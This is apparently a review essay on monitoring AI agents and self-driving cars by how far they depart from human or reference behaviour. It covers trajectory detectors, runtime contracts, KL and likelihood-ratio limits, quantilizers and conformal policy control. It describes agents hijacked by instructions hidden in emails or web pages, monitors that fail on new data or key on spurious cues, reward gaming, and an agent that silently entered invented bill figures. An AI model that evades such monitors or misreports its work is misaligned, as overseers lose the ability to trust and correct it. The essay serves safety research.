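If unhuman driving is dangerous because other people fail to predict it, it makes sense to measure their surprise. Dinparastdjadid, Supeene and Engström (2023), who work at Waymo, did this in *Measuring Surprise in the Wild*. Their model predicts a probability distribution over where a road user will be a moment later, and they compare this with where the road user actually is.

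Surprisal has two practical faults here. It is above zero even when the most likely thing happens, and for a continuous quantity such as position, it depends on how finely one divides the road. Halving the width of each division adds about 0.7 nats to every surprisal. Their alternative, Residual Information, avoids both:

R(x) = ln [ maxₓ′ P(x′) / P(x) ].

The score compares what happened with the most likely outcome. In the courier example, handing over a parcel would score 0, leaving it with a neighbor 1.0, and throwing it over the gate 6.6.

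The second measure, Antithesis, compares an earlier prediction with a new one about the same future moment. It is a KL divergence that includes only outcomes that were unexpected before and have become more likely. If a car with its turn signal on changes lanes, the new prediction is more certain, but the lane change was already expected, so Antithesis should stay near zero. If the car brakes hard for no visible reason, Antithesis rises. It can rise before the car's position has changed much, because braking immediately changes the prediction of where the car will be.

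Dinparastdjadid and colleagues applied the measures to two real events, a sudden cut-in and a car that stopped abruptly during a right turn. They suggest using the measures both offline and in the car, but two hand-picked events cannot show how often a live alarm would be right.

Dinparastdjadid and colleagues also point out that a surprise may be irrelevant. A car that stops unexpectedly on a parallel road is no danger to you, so a monitor must select the road users and actions that matter. Closeness alone is also a poor sign of danger, because people often pass close to each other on purpose, as when a cyclist cuts just behind a moving car. The researchers therefore propose defining a traffic conflict by both surprise and closeness, which could reduce false detections. FIPER's rule for robot arms also requires two signs of trouble, but here the second sign is about the physical hazard itself.

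*Surprise Potential as a Measure of Interactivity in Driving Scenarios* (2025) presents a related offline score that rates scenes instead of behavior. The score estimates how far other road users would have to depart from their intended paths if, for example, a vehicle suddenly braked. It can help choose demanding test scenes, but a high score doesn't mean anyone in the scene is driving badly.

### Alarms inside the car

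Advani and colleagues used recordings to test monitors that are meant to run while a car is driving. In 31% of the 5,119 recorded moments, the plan from a planner called VAD was on average more than 2 meters from the human path, or it led to a collision that the human driver had avoided.

They first applied density scores like those in the robot experiments to the planner's internal view of the scene. These were almost useless, with AUROCs of 50% and 53%. Similar scores were better at finding errors in a program that draws lane maps, with AUROCs of up to 73%, so unfamiliarity can be informative about perception even when it isn't about plans.

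A second monitor learned from examples of bad plans. Its inputs were the car's own motion, the driving command (such as "turn left") and the planned path. The table gives its AUROC for several kinds of failure.

| Failure the monitor predicts | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Plan more than 2 m from the human path on average | 92% |
| Plan more than 1 m to the side of the human path | 91% |
| Plan touches the road boundary where the human did not | 82% |
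| Plan passes within 1 m of another road user | 70% |

The monitor predicted departures from the human path very well, but it was much less accurate about close passes, which are closer to danger. A developer who looked only at the first row might expect far more protection than the monitor provides. The score for close passes is low partly because this monitor had no information about where other road users were. But access to the planner's internal activity did not clearly improve the results, and a monitor that used VAD's internal data on other road users also scored only 70%.

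A high AUROC can partly reflect how well a monitor distinguishes turns from straight roads. The monitor reached 92% at predicting when a plan's final direction would differ from the human's by more than 10 degrees. The driving command alone reached 80%, because such differences are common in turns and rare on straight roads. In sharp curves, where the failures were most common, every monitor performed close to chance.

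The recordings show where a plan would have led, but VAD never drove the car. The experiment therefore cannot show whether an alarm would have come early enough to prevent a crash, or how often a driver would have had to respond to a false alarm.

Another approach, which PACS uses for robot arms, is to check for hazards instead of similarity to human behavior. *AutoAgent0* (2026) wraps a driving planner in a program that checks each plan against explicit safety criteria. If no plan passes, a recovery policy takes over. Like PACS, it covers only the hazards its criteria describe. It also needs an accurate view of the scene.

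### Driverless cars on public roads

Crash records provide some evidence about whether safe driving has to be human-like. According to Waymo, its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas by the end of June 2026. Compared with human benchmarks for the same distance, they were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse. The company puts the difference at 841 injury crashes, which implies about 185 for its cars and about 1,025 for human drivers.

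These figures count crashes regardless of who was at fault, so they would include any caused by Waymo's cars surprising people into hitting them. The number of such crashes must be small compared with the number the cars avoid.

Waymo produced these figures itself, but insurance claims show a similar pattern. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarizes a comparison over 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than human drivers. The reductions were still 86% and 90% when compared with people driving recent cars with modern driver assistance, so better brakes and warning systems cannot explain most of the difference.

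The reductions also vary by type of crash. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarizes a comparison of eleven crash types over 56.7 million miles, in which collisions between vehicles at intersections fell the most. Waymo reports 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

A perfect copy of the average human driver, in the same car and on the same roads, would crash as often as that driver does. Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers, so they must act differently from people in some of the moments that lead to crashes. An alarm that treated every departure from human driving as a danger would wrongly flag the departures that make these cars safer.

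However, the crash records do not show how often such an alarm would go off. At the benchmark rate, a human driver is involved in an injury crash about once every 260,000 miles. A car could drive exactly like a person for almost all of that distance and avoid the crash by braking half a second earlier. To find out whether safe driverless cars differ from human drivers most of the time or only in rare moments, someone would have to score their ordinary driving with a model of human driving and compare the scores with the crash records.

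## Can the signal watch over language-model agents?

Language-model agents write code, browse websites and call tools such as email clients or payment services. There are far fewer recordings of people doing this work than of people driving.

### What a run consists of

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TrajAD*, write the trajectory of such an agent as an instruction I followed by three items for each step:

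T = { I, (r₁, a₁, o₁), (r₂, a₂, o₂), …, (rₙ, aₙ, oₙ) }.

The agent writes a thought r, takes an action a and receives an observation o. An agent handling a refund might reason that it needs the order details, call a lookup tool with the order number, and read the returned record.

Recordings of people contain keypresses, clicks and screenshots but not thoughts, so a human model provides a baseline for an agent's actions but not for its written reasoning.

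### Recording people at work

Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, hired 48 freelancers, three for each of 16 office tasks, and built a tool to record their screens and input. Four agents did the same tasks. Current agents are more capable than those from 2025, but comparing their work with people's is still difficult.

An average human run contained 5,831 raw actions, or 981 with consecutive keypresses and scrolls merged, while an average agent run contained 34. One reason is that an agent can enter an entire file in a single action, while a person types it phrase by phrase. On tasks that both completed, the agents took 88.3% less time and 96.4% fewer actions, so an alarm based on pace would go off on almost every run.

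People and agents also used different tools. People made slides in PowerPoint and cleaned data in Excel, while the agents wrote code 93.8% of the time, even for design work. When Wang and colleagues compared detailed steps, the agents matched 34.9% of the steps for which people used code and 7.1% of the steps for which they didn't.

Even among the human recordings, 24.5% of the workflows involved AI tools. People who worked without AI shared 84.0% of their steps with each other, while those who handed whole tasks to an AI shared only 40.3% with the people who worked without AI. Anyone collecting demonstrations now has to decide whether such work counts as human behavior.

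Comparison is also harder when separate systems record the human and the agent. *LongPuzzleBench* (2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with a person on visual puzzles. Its two recorders differ, so it uses only measures of the puzzle's state that both recorded. It also has only one human run per puzzle objective, which cannot show how much people vary.

### Different keystrokes, similar methods

Agents look much more human when the comparison ignores how they enter each command. Wang and colleagues found that people and agents shared 83.0% of their broad steps, nearly always in the same order. *Comparing Computer Use Behavior Across Multiple Levels of Abstraction* (Gubbi Mohanbabu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect by labeling the same desktop recordings at several levels of detail. The table gives the similarity of recurring patterns, on a scale from 0 to 100, for an agent that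 uses a mouse and keyboard.

| Level of description | Agent and sighted people | Sighted people with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Operations, such as a click or keypress | 42.8 | 86.2 |
| Methods, such as editing a paragraph | 73.5 | 76.8 |
| Goals, such as exporting a file as a PDF | 77.5 | 76.8 |

A monitor that compared clicks would flag this agent constantly, but one that compared methods would rate it about as typical as another person. Comparing clicks would also be unfair to blind users, who work with a keyboard and a screen reader. Navigation made up 70.8% of their actions and 39.7% of sighted users' actions, although the two groups mostly used the same methods.

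The agent left out some things that people do, such as looking for help and closing extra windows. It pursued 45 distinct goals across its runs, compared with 86 for the sighted users, though a group of people would probably show more variety than one agent. Failing to ask for help may be harmful, unlike leaving a window open, but a monitor would have to detect when help was needed.

Restricting people and agents to the same tools removes part of the difference between them. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 84 tasks in text-based terminal programs to six experienced people and an agent, all of whom could use only the keyboard. They scored the similarity of two key sequences by how many edits it takes to turn one into the other, with 100 meaning identical. On the typical task, two people scored 28.6, and a person and the agent scored 34.1. By this measure, the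 agent was no less similar to a person than another person was, even though navigation keys made up less of its input (14.2%, against 42.4% for people) and it rarely deleted anything.

Repeated runs of the agent resembled each other far more than they resembled the human recordings, scoring between 73.9 and 85.7 on four measures of similarity. This suggests that comparing an agent with its own past runs could reveal smaller changes in behavior than comparing it with human recordings, although Hu and colleagues did not test a monitor.

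### Three baselines

People sometimes describe any unusual agent behavior as a departure from normal, but there are three different things to depart from.

Human demonstrations show what people do in the agent's position. Of the three, only they bear directly on the argument that people avoid most catastrophes, and they are the hardest to collect.

The agent's own past runs show what it usually does. An operator can easily collect thousands of them, in the same format and with the same tools as the runs to be monitored. They are well suited to detecting hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page and the agent follows them. They cannot reveal harmful behavior that has been present from the start, and a harmless upgrade to the underlying model may make every run look unusual.

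A pretrained language model estimates what people are likely to write, and developers already use such models as the reference for KL budgets in fine-tuning. But how often people write about an action can differ from how often they take it. A command that erases a disk appears in many manuals and warnings, so a text model may assign it a high probability, while it may assign a low probability to a harmless call to a company's private software. Low surprisal under a text model therefore does not show that a careful employee would have taken the same action.

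The two detectors below learned from acceptable agent runs, with invented errors for testing or training. Neither measures how far an agent's behavior is from a model of how people work.

### Trajectory Guard

*Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) presents a small, fast detector for language-model agents' plans. Advani first treated bad plans as outliers. A standard network turned each step of a plan into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the step's meaning, and these embeddings were averaged to represent the whole plan. Three common outlier detectors then looked for unusual averages.

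The best of the three had an F1 score of 0.69, and the others scored 0.55 and 0.53. Flagging every plan in the test would have scored about 0.63. Averaging had diluted the unusual step, just as the total diluted the thrown parcel in the ten deliveries.

In the second attempt, Advani tested whether a plan suited its task rather than whether it was unusual in general. Advani trained the embeddings so that each plan was close to its own task and far from other tasks. This raised the F-1 score to about 0.82, but the detector still did not account for the order of the steps and performed poorly when the format changed.

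The final design reads the steps in order and compresses them into a single vector. Training minimizes

L = L(match) + 0.5 · L(reconstruction).

The match term is small when the plan's vector is close to its task's vector and far from the vectors of other plans. The reconstruction term is small when the network can rebuild the original steps from the plan's vector, which is easier for familiar sequences. In validation, the match term alone gave an F-1 score of 0.82, the reconstruction term alone gave 0.75, and the two combined gave 0.92.

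On the two main test sets, Trajectory Guard scored 0.88 and 0.94. Its precision and detection rate together imply a false-alarm rate of about 5%. It takes 32 milliseconds per plan on a graphics processor, while the large language models that Advani tested as judges take more than half a second. The best of these judges was slightly more accurate, at 0.95. Trajectory Guard did worse on long plans, where an operator is least able to watch every step. Its score fell from 0.96 for plans of two to five steps to 0.87 for plans of 11 or more.

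The anomalies in these tests were synthetic. GPT-5 was told to insert one to three wrong steps into good plans and to make them plausible but illogical. In one example, a plan for changing a phone contract also searches for new apps to download. In another, the agent closes the music app halfway through looking up songs. A few of the inserted steps were dangerous, such as deleting a file at a risky location, but most of the published examples are just out of place.

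Advani also tested the detector on two outside collections of failures. It caught 86% of 3,802 runs from a security benchmark and 92% of 184 failures in multi-agent systems. Neither collection contained harmless runs, so they provide no false-alarm rate.

### TrajAD

Liu, Zhang and colleagues wanted their verifier to find the first wrong step as well, so that an agent could go back to that point and try again. They started with expert runs in mathematics, reasoning, programming, web browsing and simulated household tasks, and damaged them in one of three ways:

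- To make a task fail, they replaced a sound thought with a flawed one, or an action with a call to the wrong tool.
- To make a run inefficient, they inserted loops or detours that did not change the result.
- To make an agent continue when it should stop, they removed a tool it needed, or told it that the task was finished and had it carry on.

A language model then completed each damaged run in a way consistent with the error. The researchers had chosen where to put each error, so they did not have to label it by hand. People who checked 500 examples agreed with the location in 94.5% of cases. The full set has 63,484 runs, half of them damaged.

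Four general-purpose models, given instructions but no special training, had macro-F1 scores (the average of the F1 scores for normal and damaged runs) between 31% and 70%. TrajAD, a model with 4 billion parameters trained on these examples, scored 82%. TrajAD also found the exact error and described it roughly correctly 54% of the time, while the general models did so less than 10% of the time. But the general models had only 4 to 8 billion parameters, so the comparison is poor evidence about the leading models of 2026.

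TrajAD partly generalized to new kinds of tasks. A version trained without household tasks scored 83% on them, almost the same as a version trained with them, but it located errors less often (38% against 53%). However, the same method produced the errors in every domain, so the test does not show that TrajAD would detect errors that arise naturally.

The damaged runs are mistaken or wasteful, and Liu and colleagues did not choose them for being dangerous. For example, wiping a clean table twice counts as an anomaly. An agent that stole a customer database without wasting a step would not clearly belong to any of the three categories.

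### New tools and new data

Such detectors may not work well outside their own test sets. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) reviewed eleven evaluations, including those of Trajectory Guard and TrajAD, and found that six had no test on data from a second source. They also trained several detectors of their own on AgentDrift, a synthetic collection of normal and hijacked runs, and tested them on recorded runs from another benchmark, AgentDojo. They did not run the published detectors.

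None of these detectors did better than chance on the new data, with AUROCs between 47% and 52%. Detectors with the same designs reached 74% to 99.6% when trained on AgentDojo itself, so the runs did contain usable signs of hijacking.

However, the detectors could succeed by learning how the data was produced. On AgentDrift, a simple classifier that counted words had an AUROC of 99.9%. One of its clues was the word "2026", which appeared in 74% of the harmless runs in the training data and 5% of the attacked ones. Trajectory Guard and TrajAD were also tested on anomalies that a language model had helped to write, and may have benefited from similar clues.

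New tools caused a milder version of the problem, as new tasks did for the robot monitors. One detector used the sequence of tool names. When Abbasi and colleagues replaced every name with an "unknown" marker, its AUROC fell from 94% to 67% and its false-alarm rate rose from 4.5% to 74%. Hiding a random fifth of the names during training kept the false-alarm rate between 5% and 7%, although the AUROC still fell to 79%. With this training, an operator could give an agent new software without causing many more false alarms, but the detector would be somewhat worse at telling attacks from ordinary work.

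A monitor called AlignmentCheck, which has no behavioral baseline, did transfer. At each step, it prompts a language model with the user's request and the agent's actions to determine whether the latest action serves a goal the user did not set. Its AUROC on AgentDojo was 93% with either of two models, although its developers had already evaluated it on that benchmark. With an open model, it flagged 90% of hijacked runs and 17% of harmless ones. Comparing an action with the user's request may work better than comparing it with what agents usually do.

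All of these tests used recorded benchmark runs, so they don't show how often an alarm would be right, or come in time, for an agent working for real customers.

### Rules in place of a baseline

A rival approach is to write down what the agent must and must not do, and have ordinary software enforce it. Ng, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract*, argue that such a contract should have two parts. The first blocks dangerous actions, for instance by requiring a person's approval before the agent deletes a database. The second requires that, before a task counts as finished, there is evidence that does not depend on the agent's own report, such as a fresh run of the tests after a software repair.

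They reviewed 52 public incidents and judged in hindsight that working safeguards of this kind could have fully prevented 40 and reduced the harm in 11. Their list of safeguards also includes trajectory monitors, so the count supports external safeguards in general but does not show that explicit rules work better than behavioral baselines. In a separate review of 12 agent systems, only two had a documented requirement for evidence before the agent could submit its work.

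He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Soteria*, tested contracts in practice. A language model turned each company policy into logical rules, and people spent a few hours per benchmark checking and completing them. One rule for an airline agent is

for every call c that cancels a reservation, there is an earlier call c′ that checked the same reservation and found that no flight had been flown.

The agent first writes a plan, and a program verifier tries to prove that every path through it obeys the rules. A second program then checks each tool call against what has happened so far in the run and blocks any that would break a rule. If it blocks one, the agent can look in the plan for another way forward.

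Soteria had no violations across 207 tasks and four language models. With the other safeguards, at most 93% of runs in any setting were free of violations. The table shows the share of tasks completed with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the four models.

| Tasks | No safeguard, all completions | No safeguard, no rule broken | Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline service | 64.0% | 52.0% | 88.0% |
| Retail service | 53.5% | 46.5% | 90.4% |
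| Files, documents and terminal | 30.2% | 11.6% | 18.6% |

In the two customer-service settings, the verified plans helped the agent do its job. In the third setting, Soteria completed fewer tasks overall than the unguarded agent, but it completed more tasks without breaking a rule.

He and colleagues counted violations with the same rules that Soteria enforces, so the perfect record shows that the enforcement works, but not that the rules cover everything that matters. They corrected some rules and added missing ones while examining the results.

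Rules also depend on tools behaving as described. *ToolContractGate* (2026) checks tool calls against approved descriptions. If a tool's behavior changes but its description doesn't, the paper treats that as a separate problem. Soteria can catch some of these changes because it also checks what each tool returns and stops if the result breaks the tool's contract.

Explicit rules also raise false alarms. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites earlier work in which formal monitors, tested on recorded runs, caught most attacks but flagged 29.3% of the harmless runs.

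### What each approach can catch

The table uses hypothetical cases at an airline to show where the approaches differ. In these cases, the monitor works as intended, and the contract has a rule about checking reservations but none about email or notes.

| The agent's behavior | Human baseline | Agent's own past runs | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skips the reservation check, as busy staff often do | Misses it | Flags it if it is new | Blocks it |
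| Emails the passenger list to a stranger | Flags it | Flags it | Misses it |
| Copies card numbers into its notes, as it always has | Flags it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Handles 500 valid refunds with a script, as it does every day | False alarm | No alarm | No alarm |

A contract needs no past data and can block a forbidden act the first time it happens, even if the act is common among people. A baseline can catch a harmful act that nobody thought to forbid, as long as the act is unusual. An operator could use both, with rules for known hazards and a baseline to flag unusual runs for people to review.

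Harm can also build up from steps that are individually ordinary and permitted. *SafetyDrift* (2026) describes an agent asked to summarize customer feedback for a team. The agent searches customer records and reads emails containing personal details. Each step is reasonable, but the agent is then in a position to share too much. The SafetyDrift monitor tracks how much private data the agent has seen, how powerful its tools have become and whether its actions can be undone. It uses these to estimate the probability that the run will end in a violation. It detected 94.7% of violations, on average 3.7 steps ahead, with a false-alarm rate of 11.8%. Because it measures accumulated risk directly, a run can trigger it without being unusual.

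Most of these monitors would miss a failure that Wang and colleagues observed. An agent was asked to copy figures from photographs of bills into a spreadsheet. It could not read the bills, so it entered plausible invented numbers without saying so. Its broad steps were the ones a person would take, and a rule requiring it to open the bills first would not have helped. An evidence requirement like the one Ng and colleagues propose could have caught the failure, but only if something other than the agent could read the bills and compare the numbers.

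## Does limiting departure from a reference policy keep an agent safe?

An alarm leaves an agent free to act until someone responds, whereas a limit restricts the agent's actions from the start. A limit therefore depends only on dangerous acts being rare under the reference policy. If they are, and engineers know the reference policy's probabilities exactly, then how rare dangerous acts are under the agent depends on what the engineers limit and when.

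During training, engineers usually subtract a penalty from the proxy reward, as ORPO does. The penalty is often λ times the KL divergence from the reference policy, where λ sets the penalty's strength. This discourages divergence but sets no maximum. If λ is 1 and some behavior raises the proxy reward by 50, the agent still gains from that behavior as long as it adds less than 50 nats of divergence. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) notes that developers often adjust λ during training to keep the divergence near a target. But that target is an average over the training situations, and nothing enforces it when the agent later meets new ones.

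When the limit is applied at deployment, a program compares the agent's probabilities for each choice with the reference policy's and lowers any that are too high before the agent samples. This also works in new situations, but the program must be able to compute both sets of probabilities.

### What a KL budget allows

Suppose an agent's KL divergence from the reference policy over a whole run is at most k nats. For any event, such as the deletion of a customer database, let p be its probability during a run of the reference policy and q its probability during a run of the agent.

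Sort all possible runs into those where the event happens and those where it doesn't. The chain rule for KL divergence then splits the total into two parts. One part measures how much the two policies differ in the probability of the event. The other measures how much their runs differ within each group, and it can't be negative. The first part alone is therefore at most k. It equals the KL divergence between a coin that lands heads with probability q and one that lands heads with probability p:

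q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln[(1 − q)/(1 − p)] ≤ k.

If p is one in a million and k is 10 nats, q can be as high as 76%. Making the reference policy a thousand times safer, so that p is one in a billion, only lowers that maximum to 52%.

The reason is that p enters the inequality through its logarithm. A slightly looser version makes this easier to see:

q ≤ (k + ln 2) / ln(1/p).

A budget of 10 nats keeps q below 1% only if p is below about 10⁻⁴³⁷. Smaller budgets limit q more tightly: with p at one in a million, a budget of 1 nat limits q to 9.5%, and 0.1 nats limits it to 1.2%. But small budgets run out quickly on long tasks, because the divergence of a run is the expected sum of the divergences of its steps. An agent that departs by 0.01 nats per step uses up even 10 nats in 1,000 steps.

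These are worst cases, but an agent can reach them if its own choices determine whether the event happens. It only has to make the event happen with probability q and otherwise act as the reference policy would. The car on the coastal road comes close to the worst case. It goes over the cliff in 63% of its runs of up to 1,000 steps, compared with 0.1% for the reference policy. Because a run ends when the car falls, the average run lasts 632 steps, and the total divergence is about 3.7 nats. At that divergence, the inequality allows a probability of up to 64%.

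### Capping the likelihood ratio

KL divergence averages the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, so an agent can stay within its budget while making one kind of disaster hundreds of thousands of times more likely. A cap on the ratio itself rules this out. If no run is more than B times as likely under the agent as under the reference policy, then adding up the probabilities of all the runs where the event happens gives

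q ≤ B p.

If an agent can make any outcome at most 100 times as likely as it is under the reference policy, a one-in-a-million event can become at most a one-in-10,000 event. This cap also keeps the KL divergence below ln 100, or 4.6 nats. But limiting only the KL divergence to 4.6 nats doesn't enforce the cap, because the agent can still raise the probability of the same event to 38%.

Between these two limits lies a family of measures called Rényi divergences, which have an adjustable order. Higher orders penalize large ratios more heavily. As Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, explain, the divergence approaches KL as the order approaches 1. At order 2 it equals ln(1 + χ²), where χ² is the chi-squared divergence, and at very high orders it approaches the logarithm of the largest ratio. For an order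 a above 1, sorting the runs into two groups as before gives

q ≤ (p eᵏ)^((a − 1)/a).

The table shows the highest q for an event with p at one in a million.

| Limit on the whole run | Budget of 4.6 nats | Budget of 10 nats |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 38% | 76% |
| Rényi divergence of order 2 | 1% | 15% |
| Logarithm of the largest ratio | 0.01% | 2.2% |

The ratio cap must apply to the whole run, because a cap on each step compounds. With a cap of 1.1 per step, a run of 100 steps can be 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800, times as likely under the agent as under the reference policy, which raises the probability of the one-in-a-million event to as much as 1.4%. After 145 steps, the cap gives no protection against that event. Keeping the ratio below 100 over 100 steps would take a cap of about 1.047 per step. Alternatively, a program could multiply the ratios as the run goes on and force the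 agent back to the reference policy once the product reaches 100. The agent could then use most of its allowance on a few important decisions.

Language-model developers already use a method with a built-in ratio cap. In best-of-n sampling, the reference model generates n answers and a reward model selects the one with the highest score. An answer can be selected only if it is among the n, so its probability rises by at most a factor of n. When n is 100, the KL divergence is at most 3.6 nats, and an answer with a one-in-a-million chance under the reference model appears at most once in 10,000 times. Another policy with the same divergence could produce that answer 31% of the time.

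### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposed a similar idea, the quantilizer, in a 2016 workshop paper. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Taylor worked, summarizes it. A quantilizer ranks the actions in a trusted distribution by expected reward, keeps the best fraction of that distribution, and picks from it at random. The trusted distribution might be the actions people take, weighted by how often they take them.

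For example, suppose an operator rewards the delivery robot for speed. Throwing the parcel over the gate is fastest, and handing it over is second fastest. Couriers throw 0.1% of parcels and hand over 70%. A robot that maximizes speed throws every parcel. A 0.1-quantilizer picks at random from the fastest 10% of courier deliveries, which include all the throws (0.1% of deliveries) and enough handovers to make up the other 9.9%. It therefore throws 1% of parcels and hands over 99%.

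A 0.1-quantilizer makes no action more than ten times as likely as it is under the reference policy. If each action has some hidden harm that is never negative, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most ten times that of the reference policy. For a 0.01-quantilizer, the factor is 100. Taylor also proved that no strategy with the same cap on this ratio earns a higher expected reward.

Subtracting a surprisal penalty from the reward doesn't give this protection. *When to use quantilization* points out that an agent which maximizes reward minus such a penalty tends to settle on one action. If that action is throwing the parcel, the robot throws it every time, 1,000 times as often as couriers do. The quantilizer's safety therefore depends on choosing at random.

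The guarantee holds only if the reward never understates how good an action is by much, though it may overstate it. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, worked out what happens when this condition fails. Suppose couriers sometimes stop to help someone who has fallen, which is valuable but slow. Selecting for speed removes this behavior. The good it did may have outweighed harm elsewhere in the couriers' work, so the robot can do worse than the cost bound suggests. Carey proved that if the hidden value of an action can be arbitrarily good or bad, only exact imitation has a guarantee.

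Carey also tested quantilizers on recordings of people in three simulated tasks with flawed rewards:

- In Mountain Car, a car had to reach a finish line, but the reward measured how far to the right it was.
- In Hopper, a one-legged robot had to move forward without falling, but the reward measured how far it leaned forward.
- In Video Pinball, the reward was the game's score, which a player could raise by trapping the ball between two bumpers.

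Agents that maximized the reward exploited the flaw in all three tasks, and the quantilizers did better. But the quantilizers clearly beat plain imitation only in Hopper, where a 0.01-quantilizer did best. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks, including pinball, the only task that met the conditions of the guarantee. The experiments trained networks to copy the selected recordings, so copying errors could have offset the benefit.

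#### Where does the trusted distribution come from?

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to picking at random from a large heap of apples, one of which is rotten. The choice is probably safe even if nobody can tell which apple is bad. But someone has to know that the heap is mostly good and decide how selective to be. Being more selective appears to improve performance until the agent fails, possibly quite suddenly.

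For example, the delivery robot throws 10% of parcels as a 0.01-quantilizer and all of them as a 0.001-quantilizer. The operator would not notice the problem from the measured delivery times, which keep improving. One commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers* suggests sampling between the 85th and 95th percentiles instead of from the top 10%. That would stop this robot from throwing parcels, but only because the worst action happens to have the highest score. If the hidden harm were in the middle of the range, skipping the top would not help.

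A trusted reference policy can also come from a source other than people. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) analyzes an agent that explores every state of its environment, picks one at random from those with a high observed reward, and stays there. Some observed rewards are false, but the agent does nearly as well as possible on average if false rewards are rare. The reason to trust it therefore depends on how few states have false rewards, and would not hold in an environment with many ways to fake a high reward.

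A quantilizer also might not remain one. *Embedded Agency* argues that it has no special reason to keep its random choice when it improves itself or builds another agent. In 2015, MIRI was more hopeful about one such case, in which the agent hands its task to a reward maximizer, because a quantilizer will seldom do this if it is bizarre under the trusted distribution. Whether it is bizarre depends on what people do. Almost a quarter of the human workflows in the office-task recordings involved AI tools, so delegation to a powerful optimizer may not stay bizarre for long.

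#### Repeated choices

Quantilizing each step separately can fail badly. Suppose a disaster requires six particular moves in a row, and people make each of them 10% of the time, independently. The reference policy completes the sequence once in a million attempts. If each move has the highest reward at its step, a 0.1-quantilizer makes all six every time.

The problem is milder if the harm of each step doesn't depend on the others. Over ten deliveries, the expected number of thrown parcels rises at most tenfold, from 0.01 to 0.1, and the tenfold limit holds for any number of deliveries. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilization to repeated decisions under a similar assumption and gives an efficient algorithm for finding the policy.

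A designer can instead quantilize whole runs, choosing one at random from the best 10% of those the reference policy would produce. Every event then remains at most ten times as likely as under the reference policy. This also keeps the agent close to what people already achieve, so it is little use for finding a treatment that nobody has thought of.

### Choosing the cap from data

Both a quantilizer and a fixed ratio cap leave someone to decide how much departure is acceptable. A hospital may know that it can tolerate false claims in 5% of answers without knowing what ratio cap would achieve this. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, use records from a safe policy to choose the cap. The method has four steps:

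1. Run the safe policy π₀ and record its actions and the loss from each one. A loss might be 1 if the action breaks a safety rule and 0 otherwise.
2. Train a new policy π₁ by any method. For each possible cap β, define a restricted policy whose probabilities are proportional to min[π₁(a), β π₀(a)].
3. Starting from the smallest β, use the safe policy's records to estimate the restricted policy's average loss. Give each record a weight equal to the ratio between the two policies' probabilities for that action. As a precaution, add one imaginary record with the worst possible loss and the largest possible weight. Stop when the estimate exceeds the user's tolerance α, and keep the last β that passed.
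4. Sample from the restricted policy by rejection. For a small β, this means drawing an action from the safe policy and accepting it with probability min[1, π₁(a) / (β π₀(a))]. If the program rejects the action, it draws another. For a large β, it's more efficient to draw from the new policy instead.

Suppose the couriers follow the safe policy and a robot trained for speed follows the new one. The table shows how the cap blends the two policies.

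| Cap β | Hands over | Leaves with neighbor | Takes to depot | Throws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 (the couriers) | 70% | 25% | 4.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 10% | 10% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 79% | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| 10 | 73% | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| 900 (the new robot) | 8% | 1% | 1% | 90% |

The final ratio can be much larger than β. When β is 10, the robot throws parcels 91 times as often as couriers do, because the restricted probabilities add up to only 0.11 and have to be scaled up to total 1. An engineer who mistook β for the final ratio would badly underestimate the departure.

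Suppose the operator tolerates the robot throwing 1% of parcels and has records of 1,000 deliveries, including one thrown parcel. At β = 1 the true rate would be just under 1%, but the imaginary record roughly doubles the estimate, to 2%. So the method chooses a cap of about 0.5, and the robot throws 0.5% of parcels.

For losses between 0 and 1, Prinster and colleagues prove that

average loss ≤ α + max(α, 1 − α) ε,

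where ε measures how much the chosen cap would typically change, relative to its size, if one record were different. If the choice is stable, the average loss is close to the target or below it. The method searches upward from the smallest cap because the risk may rise and fall as β grows, and this order ensures that every smaller cap has also passed.

The proof assumes that the safe policy's true average loss is at most α, that the losses have a known maximum, that neither policy gives zero probability to anything the other might do, and that the situations keep coming from the same distribution. After several rounds of improvement, the exact weights require too much computation, so the experiments use approximations that the proof doesn't cover. The guarantee applies to an average over situations and sets of records, so it can't show that a particular answer is safe for a particular patient.

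Rare disasters are especially difficult to guard against. The method adds an imaginary violation to the safe policy's records, so even if the real records contain none, a tolerance of 1% requires at least 99 records and a tolerance of one in a million requires at least 999,999. With fewer records, the method permits no departure from the safe policy.

#### The three experiments

In the first experiment, Prinster and colleagues removed claims with confidence scores below a threshold from a language model's answers to medical questions, to limit the share of false claims among those that remained. The calibrated threshold kept that share within the target at every level tested, while keeping at least as many true claims as the competing methods and often many more. The experiment tested the statistical theory behind the method but not the ratio cap, because the filtering took place after the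 model had written its answers.

The second experiment did use the cap. A program chose which data points to learn from next in three datasets, on robot-arm movement, airfoil noise and healthcare use. It tended to choose uncertain points, which were often ones the researchers had marked as off-limits. With a tolerance of 20%, the method kept violations at the target while the program's predictions improved. In some cases, they became more accurate than those of an unrestricted program.

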